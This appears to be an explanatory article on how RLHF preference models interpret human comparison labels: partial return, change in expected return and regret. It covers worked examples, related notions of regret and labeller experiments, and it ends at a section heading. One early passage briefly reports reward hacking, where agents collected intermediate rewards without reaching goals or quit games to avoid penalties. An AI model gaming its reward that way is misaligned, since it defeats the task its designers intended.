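# Outcomes or Decisions: What Human Preference Labels Judge and What Reward Models Learn from Them

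## How comparison labels become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of behaviour. In its most common form, a person, the labeller, looks at two behaviours and says which is better. A program turns many such answers into a numerical measure of good behaviour, and the AI system learns to score highly on that measure. Researchers developed the method largely on simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known through its use in training ChatGPT.

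Labellers can base these labels on results or on choices. Suppose a lottery ticket costs two dollars and pays out ten dollars one time in ten. A buyer takes a ticket and wins, while a saver keeps the two dollars. A labeller who judges results prefers the buyer, who ends up eight dollars ahead, but one who judges choices prefers the saver, because a two-dollar ticket returns one dollar on average. They give opposite labels even though both understand the lottery and prefer more money to less, and the learning system receives only the label. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use buying a lottery ticket as their example of a poor decision with a lucky outcome. They suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which way they judge.

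### From a label to a trained policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each step of behaviour by how good it is in itself. The agent then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses a household robot and a car in busy city traffic as examples of how hard it is to write a suitable rule. It also describes agents that exploited rules that had looked sensible. Some gathered intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others left a game early to avoid penalties. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither specify nor perform, and RLHF relies on that ability. The survey traces the use of comparisons to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011.

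*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the version that became standard. The system it describes repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts according to its current policy, the rule that says how it acts in each state. The system cuts the recording into segments, which are short stretches of behaviour made of states and actions. In this work a segment was a video clip of one to two seconds.
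2. A labeller watches two segments and picks one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The system drops the pairs marked "can't tell" and keeps the rest. An average answer took three to five seconds.
3. The system fits a reward model to the labels. The reward model is an estimate of the reward function behind the labeller's answers, usually in the form of a neural network.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the estimated reward as possible. The new policy produces new behaviour, and some of it goes back to the labellers.

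The steps run at the same time, and it matters that labellers keep giving new labels throughout training. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. With new labels throughout, 700 human answers were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers, given in under an hour, although nobody had a reward function for a backflip.

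The recipe for language models is similar. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three stages: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The labeller usually compares two written responses to the same prompt. RLHF is now one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, alongside instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

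### States, values and advantages on a small grid

Reinforcement learning provides exact terms for the disagreement over the lottery ticket, and a small task is enough to introduce them. An agent starts on a four-by-four grid with a goal in one corner. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and loses one point with each move. The task ends when the agent reaches the goal.

The state, $s$, is the situation the agent is in, here the square it occupies. An action, $a$, is a move. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function, $r$, assigns −1 to every move. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

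$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A direct route of four moves has a return of −4 if $\gamma = 1$, and about −3.44 if $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next move counts, and since every move has a reward of −1, the agent has no reason to head for the goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems treated each response in a conversation as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. In that reading, the state is the conversation so far, the action is a whole response, and a segment is one action long.

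The state value, $V^*(s)$, is the return an agent can expect from a state if it behaves optimally from there; the star stands for optimal behaviour. On the grid, with $\gamma = 1$, it is minus the number of moves to the goal. The action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking a particular action first and behaving optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\,\right]$$

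where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance. From a square four moves away, a step towards the goal has an action value of −1 − 3 = −4. A step away from it has −1 − 5 = −6.

Subtracting the state value gives the advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much worse it is, in expectation, than the best available action, so the best action always has an advantage of 0 and no action has a higher one. The step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and the step away has −2 because the agent wastes one move going out and another coming back.

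Both steps earn a reward of −1, but their advantages differ. In the lottery, a winning buyer has a higher reward than a saver but a lower advantage. If reward is money gained, the winning buyer gets 8 and the saver gets 0. The advantage is −1 for buying and 0 for saving, whether or not the ticket wins.

### From scores to a probability and a loss

Real labels are inconsistent. In one project that trained a language model to follow instructions, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, Kaufmann and colleagues report, and that was after a screening test. A learning system therefore needs a formula for the probability of a label. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score $f$ and makes the probability depend on the difference between the scores. For segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, with $\succ$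 standing for "the labeller prefers":

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}$$

The left-hand fraction is a Boltzmann distribution over two options. Dividing its top and bottom by $e^{f(\sigma_1)}$ gives the right-hand fraction, which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a four-point lead gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

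Suppose a labeller perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the labeller's choices follow the logistic formula exactly. Many versions multiply the scores by a rationality coefficient, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the labeller chooses at random, and at very high values the labeller almost always picks the better option. Standard methods use the same $\beta$ for all labels, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it with context. Christiano and colleagues made a cruder correction by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

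Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards under which the actual labels are most probable. Each label becomes a pair of weights, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$: 1 and 0 if the labeller prefers the first segment, 0 and 1 for the other, and a half each for a tie. The system then minimises the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all the labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\,\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\,\right]$$

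One label from the grid compares two segments that start on the same square, four moves from the goal. In segment T the agent takes two steps towards the goal. In segment W it takes two steps away and ends in the far corner. The labeller prefers T, so the loss for this pair is $-\log P(T \succ W)$. If a half-trained reward model gives T a score of 1.5 and W a score of 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Widening the gap to two points raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. If the labeller had preferred W, the loss at the original scores would have been 1.31, and widening the gap would have increased it.

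*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt therefore changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so a reward model's output has no meaningful zero.

### What the formula leaves open

The calculation above took the scores 1.5 and 0.5 as given. But a reward model scores single steps, while the formula takes one score for a whole segment. A preference model connects the two. It is an assumed formula for how a labeller's reward function produces labels. Knox and colleagues note that the loss is under-specified until someone chooses a preference model, because there is no probability to take the logarithm of.

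The choice can change the loss a great deal. The table below gives the loss for three possible labels, with the reward function fixed at its true values (−1 per move on the grid and money gained in the lottery). One column gives the loss if the labeller adds up the rewards in each segment, and the other gives the loss if the labeller adds up the advantages.

| Label | Loss if labellers sum rewards | Loss if labellers sum advantages |
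|---|---|---|
| Prefers two steps towards the goal to two steps away | 0.69 (scores −2 and −2) | 0.02 (scores 0 and −4) |
| Prefers the winning buyer to the saver | 0.0003 (scores 8 and 0) | 1.31 (scores −1 and 0) |
| Prefers the saver to the winning buyer | 8.00 (scores 0 and 8) | 0.31 (scores 0 and −1) |

A loss of 0.69 means that the model gives each of the two possible labels a probability of one half. Under the summed-reward assumption, the grid's true reward function therefore does not explain why anyone would prefer the agent that walks towards the goal. Fitting will raise the estimated reward for steps towards the goal and lower it for steps away, although the true reward is the same for both. Under the summed-advantage assumption, the true reward function already explains the label almost perfectly, so fitting will change little. The two assumptions disagree more strongly about the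 lottery, where the label that is nearly certain under one is the less likely one under the other.

All of this is a claim about people rather than a property of the data, and it adds to the claims already built into the logistic formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* explicitly states the basic premise that people have a hidden reward function that generates their preferences, or at least that it is reasonable to model them that way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways people violate the model. Their preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different features decide different comparisons. Labellers also differ from one another, and the mixture of types that produced the labels cannot be identified from pairwise comparisons alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labels are judgements people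 make under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

The formula can misrepresent labellers who disagree about standards. Suppose half of them judge results, half judge choices, and all are perfectly consistent. When shown the buyer and the saver, they split evenly. The formula can only account for an even split by giving the two behaviours equal scores, even though none of the labellers thinks they are equal.

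The modern convention of summing rewards goes back to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depends on the sum of estimated rewards over its length, without discounting, though a footnote said discounting would also have been reasonable. Their instructions suited this assumption, telling the contractors who labelled the clips to choose the one "in which better things happen", to judge only what they saw in it, and, in the Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The fit was still loose in places, such as the racing game Enduro, where labellers tended to give credit for any progress towards passing another car.

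Researchers had already interpreted human feedback in more than one way. In earlier systems, people rewarded or punished an agent directly as it acted. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treated these signals as action values, while the later COACH treated them as advantages. For comparisons, the summed-reward interpretation became dominant. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) write in *SP3O*, a paper on training policies from labelled segments without a reward model, that most of the literature still assumes it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) identifies two mainstream preference models, one based on summed reward and one on regret, the total shortfall of a segment's actions from the best available ones. Assmus and colleagues criticise summed reward because it can miss the difference between an agent approaching its goal and one moving away. They criticise regret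 because it requires the labeller to know what optimal behaviour would be, which the labeller may not. Their own model requires only a rough sense of how the agent will do if it carries on as it is.

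## Three quantities a labeller might be judging

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, describes three candidates for the score a preference model gives a segment. Partial return is the reward the agent collects within the segment. Change in expected return also accounts for how good the agent's starting and ending positions were. Regret measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available.

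The three models differ only in this score. All assume a labeller who understands how the task works, and none allows for risk aversion or other quirks of human judgement.

### The formulas

A segment $\sigma$ of $n$ steps visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. In each state except the last, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The formulas below use no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Once a task is over it yields no more reward, so a terminal state has value 0.

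Partial return is the sum of the rewards:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

Change in expected return adds the value of the end state and subtracts the value of the start state:

$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

At the start, the agent can expect $V^*(s_0)$ if it behaves optimally. By the end, it has collected some rewards and can expect a further $V^*(s_n)$. The formula gives the difference between the two totals, which is how much better or worse off the agent is than it could have expected at the start.

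Regret adds up the shortfall of each action:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[\,V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\,\right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

A segment's regret is 0 if every action in it is a best available action, and positive otherwise. Since lower regret is better, the score in the logistic formula is the negative of the regret.

Knox and colleagues, who proposed this model in 2022, derive the formula for regret in two stages. They begin with a world without chance, where the shortfall of one step is the value of the state before it minus what the step brings:

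$$V^*(s_t) - \left[\,r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\,\right]$$

Summing these shortfalls over a segment cancels the value of every intermediate state, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The result is $V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum r_t + V^*(s_n)\right]$, the change in expected return with its sign reversed.

In a world with chance, this sum can penalise a good action that turned out badly. The effect of luck on a step is the difference between what the step actually brought and what the action brings on average:

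$$\text{luck}_t = \left[\,r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\,\right] - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Adding this term to the shortfall removes the effect of luck. The two expressions in square brackets cancel, leaving $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, which is the negated advantage. Summing over the steps gives the formula for regret.

The derivation also shows that change in expected return equals total luck minus regret. Luck averages to zero over many repetitions of the same action, so on average a segment's change in expected return is its regret with the sign reversed. A labeller, however, sees only one run, in which luck may not be zero.

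### Segments that stop too early to show the result

Nothing happens by chance in the grid where each move loses the agent one point. The agent starts four moves from the goal in both segments, and ends two moves away in segment T and six moves away in segment W.

Both segments have a partial return of −2. The change in expected return is −2 − 2 + 4 = 0 for T and −2 − 6 + 4 = −4 for W, so the regrets are 0 and 4. A labeller who judges partial return picks T with probability 0.5, while one who judges either of the other two quantities picks it with probability 0.98. Knox and colleagues give a pair of segments with these same totals and expect most readers to prefer the one that heads for the goal.

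Partial return produces ties like this whenever the reward stays constant until the end of a task. Knox and colleagues mention chess, go, soccer and tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly. If only the result of a chess game earns a reward, a clip of a player giving away a queen for nothing has the same partial return as a clip of excellent play, as long as neither clip shows the end of a game.

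Partial return can also be higher for the worse behaviour. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' examples, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A labeller who judges partial return prefers the drive with the higher score so far, even though the other drive follows an optimal route.

Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which a car is moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one segment, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, and the segment ends before the crash. In the other, the car is already heading for a crash and escapes with a scrape. The paper gives no numbers, but suppose a scrape is worth −1 point, a crash is worth −100, nothing else matters, and the car in the first segment can no longer avoid the crash when the segment ends.

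| Segment | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, a labeller who judges partial return has a 0.73 probability of preferring the car that is about to crash. A labeller who judges either of the other two quantities is almost certain to prefer the escape.

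The escaping car starts with a value of −1 because a scrape is the best result any driver could achieve from there. In a deterministic environment, an optimal segment can raise the state value only by as much as the penalties it incurs, which here total one point. Knox and colleagues nevertheless describe the escape as a great improvement in the car's state value. It looks great to a labeller who expected the driver to crash, and bootstrapped return can represent that reaction because it uses the labeller's own expectations in place of optimal values.

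### A good gamble that loses

In the grid and car examples, change in expected return and regret lead to the same labels. They can lead to different labels in a task that involves chance. Knox and colleagues use an example that ends after a single decision. The safe action always yields 0, and the risky action yields +11 or −10 with equal probability.

The risky action is worth $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0.5$ on average and the safe action is worth 0, so the risky action is the better choice and the start state has a value of 0.5. The advantage is therefore 0 for the risky action and −0.5 for the safe action.

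| Segment | Partial return | Luck | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble, won | 11 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Gamble, lost | −10 | −10.5 | −10.5 | 0 |

The gamble has the same regret whether it wins or loses, because the agent made the same decision in both cases. The first stage of Knox and colleagues' derivation alone would give the lost gamble a regret of 10.5 and the safe action 0.5, even though the gamble was the right decision.

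The logistic formula turns these numbers into the following label probabilities.

| Label | Judging partial return or change in expected return | Judging regret |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the won gamble to the safe action | 0.99998 | 0.62 |
| Prefers the lost gamble to the safe action | 0.00005 | 0.62 |
| Prefers the won gamble to the lost gamble | almost 1 | 0.50 |

A labeller who judges regret prefers a ten-point loss to no loss about 62% of the time, while one who judges partial return does so about once in 22,000 comparisons. The first preference is weak because the gamble is only half a point better than the safe action on average. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the gap would be five points and the probability would be 99%. In Knox and colleagues' version of the example, labellers make no errors, so those who judged regret would always choose the lost gamble over the safe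 action.

Lowering the prize from 11 to 9 reduces the gamble's average value to −0.5. The safe action now has a regret of 0 and the gamble has a regret of 0.5, so a labeller who judges regret prefers the lost gamble to the safe action 38% of the time. A labeller who judges partial return still ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. Knox and colleagues explain the difference using von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, which distinguishes outcomes from lotteries, meaning distributions over possible outcomes. A labeller who judges partial return is ranking outcomes, while one who judges regret is ranking lotteries, which depends on the size of the prizes and how likely they are.

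Change in expected return, like partial return, includes the effects of luck. Knox and colleagues wrote in 2022 that if labellers judge outcomes in a task with chance, the version of regret from the first stage of the derivation seems a fitting model, since it counts good and bad luck as well as the start and end values. Their experiments with people used a task without chance, where the choice of version made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later named this version change in expected return and treated it as a separate model. They illustrate the difference with a vehicle that can enter a tunnel and come out of another one, chosen at random. If a sheep is standing at the exit, the vehicle loses 50 points and the task ends. Labellers judging change in expected return would favour the drive that ends well, while those judging regret would favour the drive with the best decisions.

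Labellers also need different amounts of knowledge to judge each quantity. To judge partial return, they need to know only what each event in the segment is worth. To judge change in expected return, they must estimate how good two states are, and to judge regret, they must compare each action with its alternatives. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this will be less true in areas where the labeller has less expertise.

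### When the three quantities give the same labels

Partial return and change in expected return differ by $V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$. If two segments start in the same state, their start values cancel in the comparison. If both end in terminal states, their end values are 0. If both conditions hold, the two models give identical label probabilities, even when the task involves chance, which is why they could share a column in the table for the gamble.

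Regret and change in expected return differ only by luck, so they agree whenever outcomes don't depend on chance. All three quantities therefore give the same labels if the segments start in the same state, both end in terminal states and involve no chance.

On the grid, the disagreement disappears if both agents carry on to the goal by the shortest route. The agent in T arrives after four moves, with a partial return of −4. The agent in W needs six more moves after its two wasted ones and finishes with −8. The difference of four points equals the difference between their regrets, and every model now gives T a probability of 0.98. Longer segments do not help with the gamble, because it is already over when the labeller sees it and the disagreement comes entirely from luck.

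The car example depends on the start states being different. If both cars had started in the same place, a labeller judging change in expected return would only need to compare the rewards and the end positions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restrict their comparisons to segments with the same start state.

Most comparisons used to train language models meet all the conditions for agreement, at least as training usually treats them. Both responses answer the same prompt, each counts as a complete task, and nothing random happens between choosing a response and delivering it. The regret of a response is the reward of the best possible response to that prompt minus its own reward. The best possible reward is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared, leaving only the difference between their rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that single-step decisions effectively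 remove the differences between the preference models, and they expect the choice of preference model to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions. In a conversation judged over several turns, for example, a good question may get an unhelpful answer from the user, and the labeller can judge either the question or its result.

### Other meanings of regret

A segment's regret compares actions by what an agent could expect beforehand. In psychology, economics and much of machine learning, regret usually means a comparison made in hindsight, which can give the same gamble a very different regret.

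#### The emotion

*The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) defines regret as a negative emotion that people feel when they realise or imagine that their situation would be better if they had acted differently. Someone who bets on a horse may regret the bet if the horse loses, or regret not betting more if it wins. The segment regret of the bet, however, depends on the odds and the stake, and is the same whichever horse wins.

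An experiment by Zeelenberg and Beattie shows how strongly regret depends on information that arrives later. Participants proposed how to divide a sum of money with another player, who was in fact a computer program. After the program accepted their offer, some learned that they could have offered 2 guilders less, and others that they could have offered 10 guilders less. The 10-guilder group felt more regret and made lower offers in a second round against a new opponent. None of the participants could have known the figure when they made their first offer.

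Zeelenberg distinguishes regret from disappointment. People feel disappointment when an outcome is worse than they expected, and they do not usually feel responsible for that outcome. Disappointment is close to the luck term in the derivation above. The lost gamble has a luck of −10.5 and a segment regret of 0, so a person who took it would have good reason to be disappointed but not to think the decision was a mistake.

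The everyday emotion of regret can involve judging both the outcome and the decision. In *Regret in Decision Making* (2002), Connolly and Zeelenberg propose that regret about a decision has two core components: a comparison of the outcome with an alternative, and self-blame for a poor choice. Only self-blame resembles the regret of a segment. Asking labellers which behaviour they would regret more would therefore leave unclear whether they should judge results or choices.

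#### Regret theory

In 1982, the economists Bell and, independently, Loomes and Sugden published theories that add regret to the study of choice under uncertainty. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* starts from evidence that people do not always maximise expected utility when money is at stake. He suggests that money may not fully describe what they get, because they may also regret their choice if they learn that another option would have turned out better. They may give up some money to avoid that regret. Regret theory describes how people make their own choices, not how they compare two recordings of someone else's.

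It also uses a different comparison. Suppose a coin decides the gamble, and everyone sees how it lands whether or not they bet. Someone who gambled and lost compares −10 with the 0 they would have got by playing safe, a shortfall of 10. Someone who played safe falls short by 11 if the coin shows a win and by 0 if it shows a loss. The segment regrets are 0 for gambling and 0.5 for playing safe, however the coin lands.

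The two measures agree on average. The average shortfall in hindsight is 5 for gambling and 5.5 for playing safe, the same half-point gap as between the segment regrets. But the measures disagree on single cases, which are what labellers judge.

Hindsight also requires information that a segment may not contain. In *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983), Bell discusses cases where people never find out what the rejected option would have brought. A video of someone choosing the safe action usually doesn't show what the risky one would have brought either. Whether people expect to find out can affect what they choose. Zeelenberg and colleagues offered participants two equally attractive gambles, one safer and one riskier. Participants always learned the result of the gamble they chose. Most chose the safer gamble when they knew they would see its result whichever they chose, and they chose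 the riskier one more often when they knew they would see the riskier one's result. In both situations, this choice protected them from learning that the other gamble would have paid more. The segment regrets would be the same in every condition, because showing someone a result does not change the odds.

Minimax regret is an older rule, described by Savage in 1951. For each option, the decision maker works out the most it could fall short of a rejected option in hindsight, then picks the option with the smallest such shortfall. In the example, gambling can fall short by 10 and playing safe by 11, so gambling is the choice under this rule. Because the rule ignores probabilities, the choice would be the same if the chance of winning were only one in ten, even though the gamble would then be worth −7.9 on average and have a segment regret of 7.9.

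#### Regret in online learning

Online learning studies algorithms that make a series of decisions and receive feedback after each one. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, use the standard definition, which they explain as how "sorry" a decision maker is in retrospect:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\pi_t) - \min_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\pi)$$

Here $f_t$ gives the loss for each possible decision in round $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the algorithm's decision. The formula compares the algorithm's total loss over $T$ rounds with that of the best single decision in hindsight, kept for every round. Segment regret instead compares the agent's actions with the best action in each state it visits, chosen without knowing what will happen.

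Researchers also use a version without hindsight, called pseudo-regret, which compares the algorithm with the option that is best on average. Suppose there are two options, and each independently loses one point with probability one half. Any choice loses half a point per round on average, so the pseudo-regret is 0. In hindsight, the better option loses a point only when both do, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected regret after one round is therefore a quarter of a point, even though no algorithm could do better on average.

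The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses this kind of example, with any number of options, to argue that pseudo-regret is the more reasonable measure when losses are random, because a competitor that chooses in hindsight gets one try for every option while the algorithm gets only one. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead treats expected regret, which compares the algorithm with that hindsight competitor, as the true objective, and pseudo-regret as a proxy that is easier to analyse and never larger.

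The closest relative of segment regret comes from reinforcement learning theory. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, study tasks that never end, where the aim is to earn as much reward per step as possible. They define the shortfall of an action as

$$\Delta^*(s,a) = g^* + h^*(s) - r(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\,h^*(s')\,\right]$$

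where $g^*$ is the best achievable average reward per step and $h^*$ plays much the same role as a state value. It is zero for the best actions and positive for worse ones, like the negated advantage. Boone and Gaujal add up these shortfalls over a learning algorithm's run and call the total pseudo-regret. They choose it over the more usual definition in order to remove random noise that the learner cannot control, which is also why Knox and colleagues remove luck. Boone and Gaujal even calculate it for limited stretches of a run, to find out how badly an algorithm does while it is exploring. They can do so because they know the task's true rewards, whereas a system that learns from labels has to estimate the rewards from people's judgements.

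## How people judge in experiments, and whether instructions change it

To find out which quantity people judge, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards of a simulated delivery task and then asked them to compare segments. Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and check which better predicted the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same task to test whether instructions can change how people judge.

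### The delivery task

A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, one square at a time, with no randomness. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the task. Any move that doesn't end the task loses one point on white road and two on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but a coin can at best offset the points lost by moving. If the van tries to drive into a house or off the edge, it stays where it is and still loses the points for the move.

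Knox and colleagues presented the points as dollars and told participants that the aim was to maximise the van's financial result. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then twice on the study map. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers. They had designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route from most squares was hard to find. This put the regret model at a disadvantage, because it assumes that labellers recognise optimal behaviour.

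The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They removed 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 labels. Hitting a sheep is both a terrible result and a terrible decision, so the sheep filter should not favour either model. But the findings come only from the third of participants who understood the task and paid attention.

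### Which quantity the labels followed

In a deterministic environment, regret differs from partial return only by including the change in state value between the start and end of a segment. A simple test is therefore to hold the difference in partial return fixed and see whether state values still affect the labels. For example, if two steps towards the goal score the same as two steps away, labellers who consistently prefer the steps towards it must be judging more than the points in the clip.

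Knox and colleagues ran this test separately on pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly one point and by exactly two, the only gaps with enough varied labels. In each group they calculated the rank correlation between the change in state value and the labels. This measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how consistently one rises with the other. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups, and one that strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. People therefore took account of where the van started or ended, although a correlation of 0.3 leaves much of the variation in their labels unexplained.

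The other test compared how well each model predicted labels it had not been fitted to. The researchers divided the labels into ten parts, used nine to fit a single number for how consistently people followed the model, and calculated the cross-entropy loss on the tenth. They repeated this until they had calculated the loss on every part.

| Prediction | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual label |
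|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |

The last column gives the geometric mean probability for each loss. Regret predicts the labels better than partial return, but neither predicts individual labels well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the losses might differ on an ordinary sample of driving. They also tried assuming, as Christiano and colleagues had, that people sometimes answer at random, but this did not improve the predictions.

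A more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state, shows where people departed from regret. Its loss was 0.55. If partial return has a weight of 1, the regret model requires a weight of −1 for the start and 1 for the end. The fitted weights were −0.53 and 0.94. People counted the van's final position almost as much as its score, but gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires. They may therefore have credited some vans for a lucky starting position. A van that starts beside the destination and wastes a move can look better than one that starts far away and drives perfectly.

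Because the task involves no chance, these labels cannot be used to distinguish regret from change in expected return. They show that people consider more than the rewards in a clip, but not whether people favor a good decision even when it turns out badly. The instructions may also have encouraged people to look ahead. Someone who knows that the van should make as much money as possible has a reason to consider what it will earn after the clip ends. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, told their contractors to judge only what they saw. Knox and colleagues also found that the same labels tended to produce better policies when they were assumed to reflect regret.

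### Showing, training and asking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published their experiments on steering labellers in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In each experiment, they taught everyone the same rewards and varied what people saw, what they practised or what question they answered. They compared a control group with two groups they tried to steer towards different models.

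They measured the effect on the labels by cross-entropy loss under the target model and by agreement, the share of labels that match the ranking from an error-free version of that model. They also fitted a reward function to each group's labels, assuming the target model, and worked out the best policy for it. They then checked how often that policy was near-optimal under the true rewards, meaning that it closed more than 90% of the gap between random and perfect driving.

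| Method | Target model | People (steered / control) | Agreement (control → steered) | Effect on loss | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | p < 0.01 | Better |
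| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Not significant | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | p < 0.05 | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Not significant | Better |
| Rewording, task with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Not significant | Better |
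| Rewording, task with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Not significant | Mixed |

A p-value below 0.01 means that a difference at least this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the method had no effect. But the tests compare individual labels, and most groups contain only nine or ten people who gave about 50 labels each, so a few people with unusual habits could shift a whole group's results. The researchers assessed the learned rewards by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test.

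In the four experiments without chance, the control group's labels agreed with regret more often than with partial return. Some of this gap may come from ties, since many short drives have the same partial return, which then cannot rank them. Even so, the pattern matches what Knox and colleagues found and suggests that a neutral question such as "Which path do you prefer?" produces labels whose meaning the standard summed-reward formula gets partly wrong.

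#### Showing the quantity

People in the partial-return group saw each van's score for the clip. People in the regret group saw the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves so far, and the difference between them, labeled "opportunity cost". The researchers did not tell anyone to use these figures, but agreement with the target model rose to about 75% in both groups.

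This method would not work in practice, because the interface requires already knowing the reward function that we are trying to learn from the labels. The experiment shows only that people readily use a quantity once they can see it.

#### Training labellers

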